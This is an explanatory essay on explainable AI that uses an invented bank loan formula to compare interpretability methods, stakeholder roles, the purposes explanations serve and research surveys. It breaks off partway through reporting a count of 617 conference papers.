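# Explaining AI systems to different people for different purposes

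## What does it mean to explain an AI system?

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on making the behaviour and outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Most of these systems use a model, which is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as the details on a loan application, into an output, such as a score. Usually a computer fits this function to large numbers of past examples, rather than a person writing it by hand. This process is called training, and afterwards the engineers often cannot say why the function gives the outputs it does. People want explanations for different reasons. An engineer may need one to repair a fault, and a refused applicant may need one to dispute the refusal.

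*Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (Liao and Varshney, 2022) defines XAI as any technical means of making AI understandable to people, including information about training data and performance. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) limits the term to algorithms that explain a system's outputs. A bank that told customers how often its model errs would be doing XAI under the first definition but not the second.

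### A loan formula

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants as follows:

score = 2 × income in tens of thousands − 3 × missed payments + 1 × years at current address

The bank approves anyone who scores 6 or more. One applicant earns 30,000, has missed one payment and has lived at the same address for one year. Her score is 2 × 3 − 3 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 4, and the bank refuses her.

The bank, the formula and the applicant are invented, and the formula is simple enough that a reader can check every claim about it by hand. Real credit models are far more complex, and can use many more inputs and combine them in ways that no short sum captures. A model is also only one part of the system that makes the decision. Martens and colleagues point out that a working AI system may use several models that predict different things, logic that turns the predictions into actions, and business rules such as blacklists.

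### Why makers cannot read their own models

The bank's three weights (2, −3 and 1) are meaningful because a person decided what each one multiplies. In a neural network, the kind of model behind today's chatbots, most weights have no such labels. The network consists of many small units called neurons, usually arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed function to the sum and passes the outcome on. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights by small amounts to reduce the network's errors. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says that the company's researchers design the rules of training but not the behaviour that emerges, and that the billions of adjusted weights form a web that no human can easily decipher.

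The developers can print every weight and record what every neuron does on any input. David Bau, who studies the insides of neural networks at Northeastern University, told Yascha Mounk in *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks* that a neuroscientist can spend five years on a handful of neurons, while a computer scientist can look at billions of neural signals within minutes. The hard part is making sense of the weights and signals. If the loan formula lost its labels, the bank would still have the numbers 2, −3 and 1 but wouldn't know which factor each one applies to. A large network poses the same problem with billions of numbers.

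Researchers trying to label the parts of neural networks first hoped to find one neuron for each concept, but mostly did not. One neuron in an image-recognition network, for example, responded to both foxes' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores concepts as combinations of neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a toy example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together might stand for "cat", 1 and 3 for "chair", and 2 and 3 for "bread". If networks work this way, looking at neurons one at a time will mislead researchers.

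In October 2026, Cammarata seriously challenged this picture in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the AI company Goodfire. He argues that researchers, himself included, misread the early evidence, and that poor tools and ordinary design faults made neurons look more jumbled than they are. He thinks the fox-and-car neuron, for example, detects pointed shapes. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives the most informative comparison because it covers a single model, OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 XL. In 2023 Cammarata could interpret 1.7% of its 307,200 neurons. Using modern AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning.

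Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on the threshold for what counts as one thing. Even if the hypothesis holds and the sample is typical, the result is a list of about 215,000 labelled parts in a small, old model, which does not yet explain how those parts combine to produce a particular output. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has a related doubt, according to Hindustan Times. He thinks researchers may understand some of what a neuron does and still be unable to guarantee that their picture is complete.

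Tracing how the parts combine has been slow. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that tracing the steps inside its model Claude took a few hours of human effort for a prompt of tens of words, and captured only a fraction of the computation. A newer approach is to translate a model's internal states, which are lists of numbers that people can't read, into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of the model to describe such a list in words and another to rebuild the list from the description. Full understanding is no longer the main goal of Anthropic's interpretability team. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) describes a shift over the past year towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within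 18 months.

Opacity also depends on who is trying to understand the model. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) builds this into its definition of a black box, the usual name for a model whose workings people cannot follow. A model may be opaque to its developers because the computation is too complex, to a scientist because it matches no known theory of the subject, or to lay users because they can't understand any of it with common sense. The bank understands its loan formula, but the formula is a black box to the applicant for as long as the bank keeps it secret, and research on neural networks would not change that.

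### Readable models and explanations after the fact

A developer who wants an understandable system can choose a model that people can read directly, such as a short decision tree, a set of rules or a weighted sum like the bank's. Alternatively, the developer can use an opaque model and apply another technique after training to produce a post hoc explanation. Martens and colleagues see some irony in dealing with one complicated system by adding another, a separate algorithm that generates the explanation.

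Liao and Varshney report that readable models can perform comparably to opaque ones in many settings, especially where the data are well structured and the inputs are meaningful. Loan applications generally fit that description. This weakens the usual reason for accepting an opaque model, which is accuracy. Liao and Varshney add that developers also choose opaque models for convenience, because such models often need less human preparation of the data or are available off the shelf.

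Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation covers the behaviour of a whole model, and a local one covers a single output. Both take little extra work when the model is readable. The bank's formula is its own global explanation, and the line of arithmetic that ends in 4 is the local explanation of one refusal. An opaque model requires separate work for each. To get a global overview, a developer can train a small decision tree to imitate the model's predictions and then read the tree, a technique that researchers call distillation. The tree is an approximation, so its predictions may differ from the model's on unusual cases.

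It therefore matters how faithful an explanation is, meaning how accurately it reflects what the model computes. Afroogh and colleagues argue that every post hoc explanation is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness, because if it imitated the model completely, the model would no longer be a black box and would need no such explanation. This conclusion does not seem to follow, since an incomplete explanation can still be true. The statement that the bank would have approved the applicant had she earned 40,000 leaves out nearly everything about the formula, but it is exactly true, and anyone can confirm it by running the formula again. A developer could test a similar statement about an opaque model in the same way. The glossary that Afroogh and colleagues provide also has separate entries for completeness and faithfulness.

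### Four forms of explanation

Feature attribution assigns each input a number for its contribution to an output. For the refused applicant, counting from zero, income contributes +6, the missed payment −3 and the year at her address +1. For opaque models, these contributions have to be estimated. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the case, fits a simple weighted sum to the model's outputs on them and uses the weights as the estimates. SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing credit among the members of a team.

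A counterfactual explanation states which changes to the input would have changed the output. The bank would have approved the applicant if she had had an income of 40,000 (a score of 6), no missed payment (7), or three years at her address (6). Algorithms that generate such explanations generally look for the smallest change that would alter the output.

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal parts and steps produce its outputs. Its practitioners often compare it to reverse engineering, in which a programmer works back from a finished program to source code that a person can read. When Anthropic's researchers examined how Claude adds 36 and 59, they found one path that computes a rough total, another that determines the last digit, and a point where the two combine to produce 95.

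A language model can also write about how it reached an answer, either on request or as a "chain of thought" before the answer appears. When asked how it got 95, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, but the researchers had found a different procedure inside the model. A model's description of its own steps and the findings from a study of its mechanism are therefore separate kinds of evidence, even when both concern the same sum.

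### How the field took shape

Early AI systems were easier to explain because people had written the systems' knowledge down as rules. MYCIN, a medical program developed at Stanford in the 1970s, diagnosed certain infectious diseases and recommended drugs. *Enhancing Academic Advisement with Case-Based Reasoning* (2026) describes it as a system of about 500 rules that used backward chaining, meaning it started from a possible conclusion and searched back through the rules for facts to support it. A program like that can explain a conclusion by listing the rules it used, and MYCIN could set out its reasoning in detail. Physicians never used it routinely, but it influenced much later research.

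Some researchers noticed early that learning from data put this at risk. Martens and colleagues trace the concern through the 1980s, when Ryszard Michalski proposed a "comprehensibility postulate" under which the results of machine learning should be interpretable in natural language. By their account it continued into the 1990s, when others were trying to understand neural networks. Scholars disagree about how old the term XAI is. Liao and Varshney date it to the era of expert systems such as MYCIN and call the present work a second wave, whereas Martens and colleagues describe it as fairly recent and generally credited to DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense.

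The DARPA programme of 2016 turned a scattered interest into an organised field. Afroogh and colleagues credit it with bringing post hoc methods into the mainstream, but complain that models built to be readable became an afterthought. In the same year, the European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation. Liao and Varshney note that under this law people affected by automated decisions must receive "meaningful information about the logic involved", which gave companies a legal reason to care about explanation as well as a scientific one.

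Researchers then developed many explanation algorithms, but critics complained that these produced the explanations that interested researchers, a complaint Martens and colleagues repeat as a jibe about "inmates running the asylum". Human-centred work grew up in response, much of it by specialists in how people use computers. Liao and Varshney, who speak for this work, argue that explainability lies in how a person receives the explanation, not in the model, so a developer could reveal every weight in a model and leave that person no wiser. Researchers of this school therefore find out what people want to know before they choose an algorithm.

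### "Explainable" and "interpretable"

These groups have not settled on a vocabulary. Some writers treat "explainable" and "interpretable" as synonyms, others separate them, and Afroogh and colleagues have found hybrids such as "interpretable explanations". They themselves use "interpretable AI" for models that developers and experts can understand directly, and "explainable AI" only for post hoc attempts to explain models that nobody can understand directly. By that definition, the loan formula falls outside explainable AI, because the people who run it can understand it directly. Liao and Varshney would count it as about the simplest case in the field. OpenAI uses "interpretability" more loosely, for any method that helps people understand why a model produced an output, including reading what the model writes about its own reasoning.

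Even the narrower term "mechanistic interpretability" has several meanings. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined it around 2020 to distinguish his work from saliency maps, a form of feature attribution that highlights the pixels that matter most to an image model. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, count four uses. The strictest requires researchers to show which internal steps cause the output, while a looser one includes any description of a model's internals. The other two are social. One covers any work from a particular research community, many of whose members came from AI safety, and the other covers all research on how AI models work. Two papers that use the term may therefore have different methods and standards of evidence.

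The wide sense of "explainable" is more useful for working out what different people need from an explanation. It makes no difference to the refused applicant whether the bank's answer comes from a readable formula or a second algorithm, as long as the answer is true and she can act on it.

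## Who asks for explanations, and what do they want them for?

Other people besides the refused applicant have questions about the bank's formula: the person who chose its inputs, the loan officer who types in the figures, the manager who set the pass mark at 6, and perhaps one day a regulator checking whether the bank treats people lawfully. Researchers call all these people stakeholders, a word that covers anyone who builds, runs, uses or checks an AI system and anyone its decisions affect. Several schemes for sorting stakeholders overlap a good deal, but each draws attention to people whom the others emphasize less.

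### Six roles around one loan

In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) sort people into six roles by what they do in relation to the system. The table lists the roles and shows which ones the people involved in the refused loan fill.

| Role | Relation to the system | At the bank | What they want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creators | Design, build or own it | The staff who chose the inputs and weights | To make it perform better |
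| Operators | Enter inputs and receive outputs | The loan officer at the counter | To enter the right data and pass on useful results |
| Executors | Make decisions that draw on the outputs | The manager who set the pass mark | To make good decisions |
| Decision-subjects | Live with the decisions | The refused applicant | To know why, and perhaps to challenge or change the decision |
| Data-subjects | Supplied personal data for training | Past borrowers, if the bank used their records to choose the weights | To know how their data affect the outputs |
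| Examiners | Audit or investigate it | The financial regulator or ombudsman | To check its behaviour, before or after the fact |

The loan officer is not the executor. Tomsett and colleagues assign the roles this way in their own loan scenario, because the officer only passes on a decision whose logic senior staff have already settled. The applicant is therefore asking someone who can read out the arithmetic behind her score of 4 but probably can't explain why the pass mark is 6.

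Roles can be hard to assign, and one person may hold several. Tomsett and colleagues disagreed among themselves about who the executor is when a medical system suggests treatments. It could be the doctor, who chooses what to recommend and would answer for it in an investigation, or the patient, who has the final say.

Data-subjects may not know that anyone trained a system on their records. Unless they also hold another role, they never see its outputs, so explaining a particular output does not help them. They need to know what the creators did with their data. Suppose a past borrower asks the bank to delete her record. If the bank uses a neural network, her record still influences the weights until the bank retrains it. If it uses a nearest-neighbour model, which compares each new applicant directly with stored cases, the deletion takes effect at once. Tomsett and colleagues suggest that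 people may want to know this before they ask for deletion.

Unusually, examiners need to reconstruct how a past decision was made. If the bank has changed its weights since the refusal, running today's formula on the applicant's details will give a false account of that decision. The bank must either have stored the original explanation or be able to rerun the old version of the formula.

People in these roles can also have conflicting interests. A lender may worry that applicants who understand its system too well will game it. An applicant who learns that each year at an address is worth a point might be tempted to give her parents' address instead of her own. The creators and executors therefore have a reason to withhold the information that the decision-subject wants.

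### Other ways to draw the lines

*Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018), by the same five researchers, instead divides the people interested in explanation into four communities with different motives. Developers want to test and debug their applications. Theorists want to understand neural networks for their own sake, and have no obvious role in the loan example. Ethicists, who include lawyers, journalists and politicians as well as computer scientists, want assurance that systems are fair and that somebody is accountable for them. Users want help deciding what to do with an output or justifying what they did.

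The last of these groups, users, is too broad to be much help in designing an explanation. In Preece and colleagues' example of an insurance company's pricing tool, the staff who run it, the company director and the clients all count as users. By that definition, the loan officer and the woman he has just refused are both users. The paper also notes that developers, theorists and ethicists write the great majority of the literature on explainability, while users contribute very little. Much of what researchers have published about users' needs is therefore other people's opinion.

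For *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (2021), Langer, Oster and colleagues searched for publications that call for XAI in order to satisfy somebody's wishes. They found more than 100 and drew up a table of nearly 30 wishes, such as acceptance and verification. Most of the publications assert that explanation would help without testing whether it does. Where a publication didn't say who held a particular wish, Langer and colleagues mostly used common sense to decide. The table is therefore a good record of what researchers think people want, but weaker evidence of what those people actually want.

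Their own scheme has five classes: users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators. It classes the loan officer as a user and the applicant as an affected party. A deployer is the person who decides to bring a system into use, such as a hospital manager who introduces a diagnostic tool or, at the bank, whoever decided to score applicants by formula. Deployers want staff to accept the system and want it to be legal, since they are partly responsible if it is not.

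A more basic objection is that all such labels combine things that vary independently. Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, point out that those who sort people by role tend to assume that creators need debugging tools because creators know about machine learning. An auditor might want the same detailed view of single cases without having the same expertise. Sorting people from "novice" to "expert" instead measures everyone on one scale and ignores what they know from experience.

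Suresh and colleagues propose describing a person's knowledge and needs separately. They divide knowledge into formal (textbook theory), instrumental (skill with tools) and personal (lived experience and values). Each kind may concern machine learning, the subject the data are about, or the wider social setting. One of their examples of the social setting is redlining, the practice of denying loans to people in certain neighbourhoods, historically often on racial lines. They argue that an account of a loan model is incomplete if it mentions skewed data but not the policies that skewed them.

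The bank's formula shows why personal knowledge might matter. A tenants' campaigner who has never trained a model may know that landlords in one district rarely renew leases, so the formula lowers residents' scores for something they can't control. A developer looking at the weight of 1 on years at an address would see nothing wrong with it.

Suresh and colleagues tested their vocabulary on 58 papers and could describe the people in them consistently. This shows that the scheme is workable, but not that it leads to better explanations. Shorter lists are still in use. In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) also warn against relying on professional titles, and sort people by goal, technical knowledge and knowledge of the subject matter. Yet their scheme still has four groups: developers, operators, validators (such as auditors) and subjects. They rate subjects, such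 as patients and customers, as low in both kinds of knowledge. That may often be right about formal knowledge, but it leaves out what a patient knows about her illness that her doctor does not.

### What people want to do with an explanation

The purpose of an explanation is what someone wants to do with it. Suresh and colleagues list seven purposes, which they call objectives, and deliberately do not tie any of them to a role.

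Writers usually treat debugging, or finding and correcting faults, as the developers' job. But Suresh and colleagues cite a tradition of research holding that people where the system is used are often better at noticing errors, since developers rarely suffer the consequences. The loan officer, for example, may be the first to see that the formula keeps refusing people who have just moved for a better job.

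Someone who must act on an output wants to know how far to rely on it. In one study that Suresh and colleagues describe, doctors consistently asked about the specific limitations of a proposed AI tool so that they could allow for them. The person who acts on an output must often justify the action to someone else. The head of AI at a bank told other researchers that the bank needed to justify its automated credit decisions to customers.

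Some people want to use a model to learn about the world and are not interested in its predictions. One participant in another of these studies had a model that predicted surgeons' future performance, and wanted to use it to learn what makes a surgeon good. An explanation is useful for this purpose only if the patterns in the model also hold outside it.

Suresh and colleagues treat audit and legal compliance as a single purpose, ensuring that a system meets a set of standards, but it seems better to separate them. An auditor may apply a company's internal rules, or ethical or safety standards that no law requires, and looks for failures. A deployer worried about compliance wants to be able to show a court or regulator that the system has none. An explanation that reassures a deployer could easily be too selective for an auditor.

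People may also want to know how a system uses their data, or to contest a decision. Other researchers have written a great deal about recourse, the ability to get a better result in future by changing one's own circumstances, though Suresh and colleagues do not list it separately. According to *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020), a refused loan applicant has recourse only if she learns both why the lender refused her and what she could do to get the loan later. The survey stresses that answering these two questions takes different assumptions and tools.

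One piece of information can serve several purposes. Evidence that a single prediction is unreliable helps the loan officer decide whether to follow it and helps the applicant contest it. A list of purposes therefore can't replace a list of people, so some researchers combine the two.

### Purposes and recipients in one grid

CERRE's *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) does this for European law. CERRE, the Centre on Regulation in Europe, is a research organisation whose members include regulators, companies and universities. Its report identifies five purposes for explanations and four kinds of recipient, drawn from EU legislation, proposed laws, court decisions and a French code. The grid below shows the report's example of a police system for detecting terrorism risks. Each entry gives the scope of the explanation, global or local, and a dash means the report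 marks no need for one.

| Purpose | Data science team | Human operator | Citizen affected | Regulator or judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling system performance | Global and local | Global and local | – | Global and local |
| Evaluating individual results | – | Local | – | Local |
| Empowerment, or redressing unequal information | – | – | Global | – |
| Contestability | – | – | Global and local | Global and local |
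| Transparency of public administration | – | – | Global and local | Global and local |

CERRE gives a second grid, for a social media site that looks for terrorist content. It is the same as the first except that the last row is empty, because the site is not a public body. That version suits a private bank better. CERRE also adds time as a constraint, which the grid can't show. Someone who must approve each output before anyone acts on it may have very little time, whereas someone investigating a complaint afterwards has more.

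The grid reflects its legal origins. It omits debugging and scientific discovery as separate purposes because CERRE thinks market forces generally address them. One entry also looks wrong for the loan. The grid marks only global explanations as serving empowerment, but CERRE says that counterfactual explanations promote it by letting people adjust their behaviour. These are local, since telling an applicant that a higher salary would improve her credit score explains only her own result. The difference hardly matters with the bank's formula, because the applicant could work out her own case from the global rule, which she could not do with an opaque model.

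### When one person has two purposes

The grid lists more than one purpose for both the operator and the affected person. For the applicant, the important two are recourse and contesting. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) distinguish them by time. Recourse aims to change a future decision, and contesting aims to have a past one revoked. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) add that a person seeking recourse accepts that the decision was correct, while a person contesting it thinks it may have been wrong.

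If the applicant wants recourse, she needs to know what she can still change, such as earning 40,000 or staying at her address for another two years. Learning that the bank would have approved her with no missed payment doesn't help, because she can't undo the missed payment. But if she wants to contest the refusal, this is probably the most useful thing the bank could tell her, because it means the refusal depends on a single entry in her file.

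A description of the bank's formula does not tell the applicant whether the entry about her payment is correct. To check, she needs the bank's data about her, including the date of the payment and the name of the lender that reported it. If the entry is wrong, the bank should approve her under its own rule. Freiesleben and colleagues list three sorts of evidence that should overturn a decision: an incorrect value of this kind, disagreement about the applicant between models that are equally well supported, and evidence that the bank neglected and that would have changed its decision, which might include savings larger than the loan.

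The loan officer also has two purposes. First, he wants to know whether to trust the current applicant's score. The line of arithmetic helps, as does checking that he typed in the right figures. Second, he has to decide whether to keep relying on the formula. For that, he needs to know how often people who scored 6 or more failed to repay, and for which kinds of applicant the score is unreliable. He could check the arithmetic for a thousand applicants without learning that the formula underrates people who have recently moved.

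### What practitioners said they wanted

Much of this literature rests on researchers' assumptions, so even a few interviews are valuable. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI*, interviewed 18 professionals who had developed or used AI or autonomous systems. The group included former military personnel, government and private-sector scientists, and independent consultants. The researchers asked them seven prepared questions, such as how others had explained an AI system to them and what they needed to know to do their job responsibly. The interviews lasted 15 to 50 minutes and averaged 23.

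Only about half of Hoffman and colleagues' participants said that they always wanted explanations or needed better ones than they had received, though the researchers had expected everyone to want more and better explanations. Participants wanted to understand the system, and many preferred to work it out themselves. They altered inputs to see what would happen, looked for cases at the edge of what the system could handle, and asked people. One had learned more from a stranger's YouTube videos than from anyone at work. He had also found it helpful to sit beside the developers, because it was easier to ask them basic questions than to ask the sales staff, though he admitted that sitting with developers is often unrealistic.

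The study's most practical finding is that people need access to trusted engineers and vendors as well as to explanatory displays. Participants hardly mentioned the heat maps, tables of feature weights or decision trees that XAI systems typically produce, and talked instead about conversations. Hoffman and colleagues therefore list "access requirements" alongside explanation needs in the guide for developers that they drew from the interviews. Among other things, they suggest that a finished system should include a way for users to send questions to the people who built it.

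The participants also wanted to know how systems fail and mislead, and they asked about the data at least as often as about the model's inner workings. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) reports the same interest in data across several studies, but one of them is Hoffman and colleagues' study, so the agreement is not fully independent. Some participants needed an explanation they could pass on to others. One, for example, had to present results to a commander.

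Participants' needs did not follow job categories closely. All but two had worked in more than one role, and people in different roles sometimes had similar needs, as legal and contracting professionals did. This evidence from practitioners supports Suresh and colleagues' objection to sorting people by role.

The sample limits what one can conclude, because the researchers recruited through professional contacts, 16 of the 18 participants were men, and all had postgraduate degrees. Participants also had only 23 minutes for seven questions, or about three minutes each. The study records what people said they wanted and did not test whether access to engineers made them any better at using AI. Senior professionals can also reach an engineer more easily than most people, including the refused applicant, though the General Data Protection Regulation offers her something comparable. Article 22,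 which Huang and Grote quote, requires safeguards for automated decisions that include at least the right to human intervention, to express a point of view and to contest the decision.

### People the schemes overlook

No one took part in Hoffman and colleagues' study as the subject of a system's decision. *Information That Matters* (2024) partly fills this gap. In that study, people with little knowledge of AI asked questions about two systems, one for predicting employment and one for monitoring health, and researchers answered aloud. Participants asked about the data, the context, how people use the system and its technical specifications, and their questions varied with the risks and benefits they already expected. But their task was to decide whether to adopt the systems, and someone whom a system has just refused a job or a loan might ask different questions.

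Many affected people never get the chance to ask for an explanation. Dhar and colleagues note that subjects may not interact with the model directly, and Langer and colleagues note that automated decisions often happen without people's knowledge. A loan applicant who thinks the loan officer made the decision will not ask for an explanation of a formula. If she wanted the loan to repair her family's home, the refusal also affects her children. Tomsett and colleagues define a decision-subject as anyone the decision affects, which includes the children, but they name only the applicant in their loan scenario. Langer and colleagues concede that their list may be missing whole classes of people because it draws mainly on work by computer scientists.

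People in the same role can also need different things. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), a study of models for weather and climate, describes two users who make decisions based on a model's output. A farmer deciding when to plant may need an explanation of a single forecast, while a government body setting water policy may need an overview of the model. The study also suggests that affected communities are unlikely to look at attribution maps, though their experience may reveal where a model fails them.

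Two refused applicants with identical files could differ just as much in what they need from an explanation. One can wait two years for her time at the same address to raise her score to 6, so advice on recourse would help her. The other needs the money this month, and an explanation of the formula won't help her get it unless she can show that the refusal was a mistake.

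## Why do surveys conclude that one explanation cannot serve everyone?

Researchers who survey XAI generalise from cases like that of the two refused applicants to the claim that no single explanation can serve everyone. They rarely set the argument out in steps, but it seems to go like this:

1. Whether a system is opaque depends on who is trying to understand it.
2. People in different roles need to know different things about it.
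3. People differ in what they can take in.
4. An explanation succeeds only if the person who receives it ends up knowing what they needed to know.
5. The same explanation can therefore succeed for one person and fail for another.

The philosopher Paul Humphreys, writing about computer simulation, made precise the idea that opacity is relative. He called a process opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know everything about the process that is relevant to knowledge of it. A process is opaque in a stronger sense if the person could never know it in full, given the kind of creature that person is. The loan formula is opaque to the applicant only in the first sense, but a network with billions of weights may be opaque to everyone in the stronger sense.

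What counts as "relevant" may depend on what someone is trying to do. If so, the loan officer may know all three weights and still find the system opaque, because he doesn't know how often people who scored 6 failed to repay.

The conclusion in step 5 is weaker than the slogan, because it shows only that an explanation can fail for somebody, not that every explanation must. The bank could print a single sheet with the formula, the arithmetic behind the applicant's score of 4, the changes that would have got her the loan, the source of the entry about her missed payment, and the repayment record of past borrowers at each score. This system is simple enough that the applicant, the officer and the manager might well each find what they needed on that sheet. The case against a universal explanation therefore depends heavily on how much people can take in. The equivalent document for a large neural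 network would be so long that few people could find the part they needed.

Langer and colleagues review research suggesting that technical detail helps expert developers but hinders novices, and that time pressure and stress reduce how much anyone gets from the same information. But a novice who is learning to use a system may want a lot of detail, while an experienced user with a job to finish may reject a system that tells them more than they need. Langer and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people judged information about purpose more useful when asked to name a thing's function, and information about mechanism more useful when asked to name a cause. This supports the claim that the explanation people need depends on what they want to know, since the participants were similar and only the question differed.

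### From a method to a satisfied need

Langer and colleagues also give the clearest account of what it means for an explanation to succeed. They describe a chain in which a method produces information about the system, a person engages with that information and comes to understand the system better, and this understanding affects whether the person gets what they wanted. Circumstances such as time pressure or the stakes influence both how well the information produces understanding and how far the understanding satisfies the person's need.

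An explanation helps a bank's applicant only if every step works: an algorithm finds that an income of 40,000 would have been enough, the bank tells her, she understands that she was 10,000 short, and she knows what to aim for.

An explanation method may not produce the information a person needs. If a bank sends a rejected loan applicant only the feature attribution for her score, she can't work out what would have got her the loan. She would also need to know the pass mark and how much another year or another 10,000 would change her score.

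A person may misunderstand correct information. If the bank sends her the formula and she overlooks the words "in tens of thousands", she will use 30,000 instead of 3, get a score of 59,998 and conclude that the refusal was an obvious mistake. Langer and colleagues suggest checking for such misunderstandings by asking people to describe how the system works or to predict its output for a given profile. Asking her whether the letter was clear would not reveal her error.

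Finally, the applicant may understand the system perfectly and still not get what she wants. Langer and colleagues distinguish between whether a system is fair and whether a person can tell if it is. An explanation contributes directly to the second. If she wants the bank to stop penalising people who have recently moved, a good explanation will show her that it penalises them, but it will not change the formula. Understanding can even work against what a person wants. Someone who learns when a system fails may trust it less, and in an earlier experiment by Langer and others, extra information about an automated hiring system made it seem more transparent but less acceptable.

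Only some of these failures call for a different explanation. If the applicant has the wrong information, or can't follow it, the bank should explain differently. If she understands the formula but objects to it, another explanation won't help, and the bank has to defend the formula or change it. So a long list of unmet needs doesn't by itself show that many kinds of explanation are needed.

The chain is a proposal, and Langer and colleagues call for experiments on each link. Their claim that explanations satisfy needs through understanding also seems too strong in some cases. An applicant could successfully follow the instruction "reapply in two years" while barely understanding why it works.

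### What the surveys counted and what they assert

Gerlings, Shollo and Constantiou (2020), in *Reviewing the Need for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (xAI)*, searched seven databases for work from 2016 to 2020 and found 221 articles. They discarded technical papers that never discussed why anyone needs explanations, followed up citations, and ended with 64 articles. One of the three researchers read every article and noted recurring topics, which all three grouped into four debates: why people want XAI, whether explanations should be complete or easy to understand, what humans expect of an explanation, and which techniques produce one.

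Gerlings and colleagues report that few of the papers they reviewed address different levels of knowledge about AI, and even fewer address the diversity of stakeholders. Most refer simply to "the user". This is stronger evidence of neglect because the review had already excluded the papers least likely to discuss people. But Gerlings and colleagues give no number for "few". Their recommendation that researchers consider the relevant stakeholders was also partly built into the method, because they started from a view of AI as both a social and a technical system and checked whether researchers had considered those stakeholders. They found a gap in the literature, but it is only a prediction that filling it would produce better explanations, and they say the field needs empirical studies to find out.

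The debate about how complete an explanation should be affects whether one explanation can serve everyone. A complete account of a model may be too much for its reader, while a simple one may persuade people without informing them. Gerlings and colleagues conclude that the reader's expertise will influence how sophisticated an explanation can be, but that researchers still need to study how much of a complete explanation people can do without.

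In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (Longo, Brcic and colleagues, 2023), nineteen researchers from fields including computer science, philosophy and psychology pooled their views in a manifesto of 27 open problems, sorted into nine groups. One group consists of three problems about fitting explanations to stakeholders, domains and goals. In their example of how domains differ, an explanation of a self-driving car's behaviour has to deal with traffic regulations and can largely ignore who the passengers are, whereas an explanation of medical advice has to deal with the particular patient. They argue that an explanation that is universally applicable, precise and compact must leave out details that make it effective in any one domain.

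That is a good reason to doubt that a single text could cover both cars and clinics, though few people would propose one. It is weaker evidence that a doctor and a patient need separate explanations of the same advice. The manifesto records what a group of specialists agreed on, and its 27 problems are the ones they chose to list. The count they do cite concerns evaluation. An earlier review had found that only 36 of 127 works on counterfactual explanations included any evaluation by people.

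The 2025 surveys add material but do little more to test whether one explanation can serve everyone. In *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) searched eight databases and analysed 100 articles on user studies. They sorted researchers' definitions of explainability into five dimensions and their measures of it into six. This shows that researchers define and measure explainability in different ways, not that users need different explanations. One team could measure trust and another comprehension, and the same explanation might still do well on both.

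*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) compiles 112 questions that people might ask about a system, from its data to the quality of its results. It describes a typical failure when engineers hand over a model. The engineers supply a ranked list of influential variables and think they have explained the model, but the managers want to know why one variable outranks another, how the prediction would change if they intervened, and whether the data are reliable in all conditions. Paterakis and colleagues say they draw on personal insight and practical experience as well as the literature. They also sort users into three groups by competence in AI, from data scientists down to domain experts, which is the single scale that Suresh and colleagues objected to.

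These papers are not all independent. Timo Speith co-wrote both the manifesto and the paper by Langer and colleagues. Langer and colleagues took their five classes of stakeholder from a 2020 survey by Arrieta and others, and Gerlings and colleagues relied on the same survey for theirs. Paterakis and colleagues cite the manifesto. Their agreement shows that the claim is well established in the field, which is some reason to take it seriously, but it doesn't amount to five separate confirmations.

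### A count of 617 papers

In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue that explanations rarely influence real work because researchers keep inventing explanation methods before deciding what the methods are for. To support this, they made a much larger count, covering 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. They date the papers to 2023–2024, although their breakdown also includes ICLR's 2025 meeting.

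A language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, did the reading. After a keyword search of the abstracts, the model decided which papers were mainly about explainability and answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each. The questions concerned what a paper claimed to do, such as running a user study, and not whether it did it well. By this count:

- 77% of the papers proposed a new method.
- 11% gave a formal definition of what they meant by explainability or interpretability.
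- 56% tested whether explanations were faithful to the model.
- 11% ran a user study.

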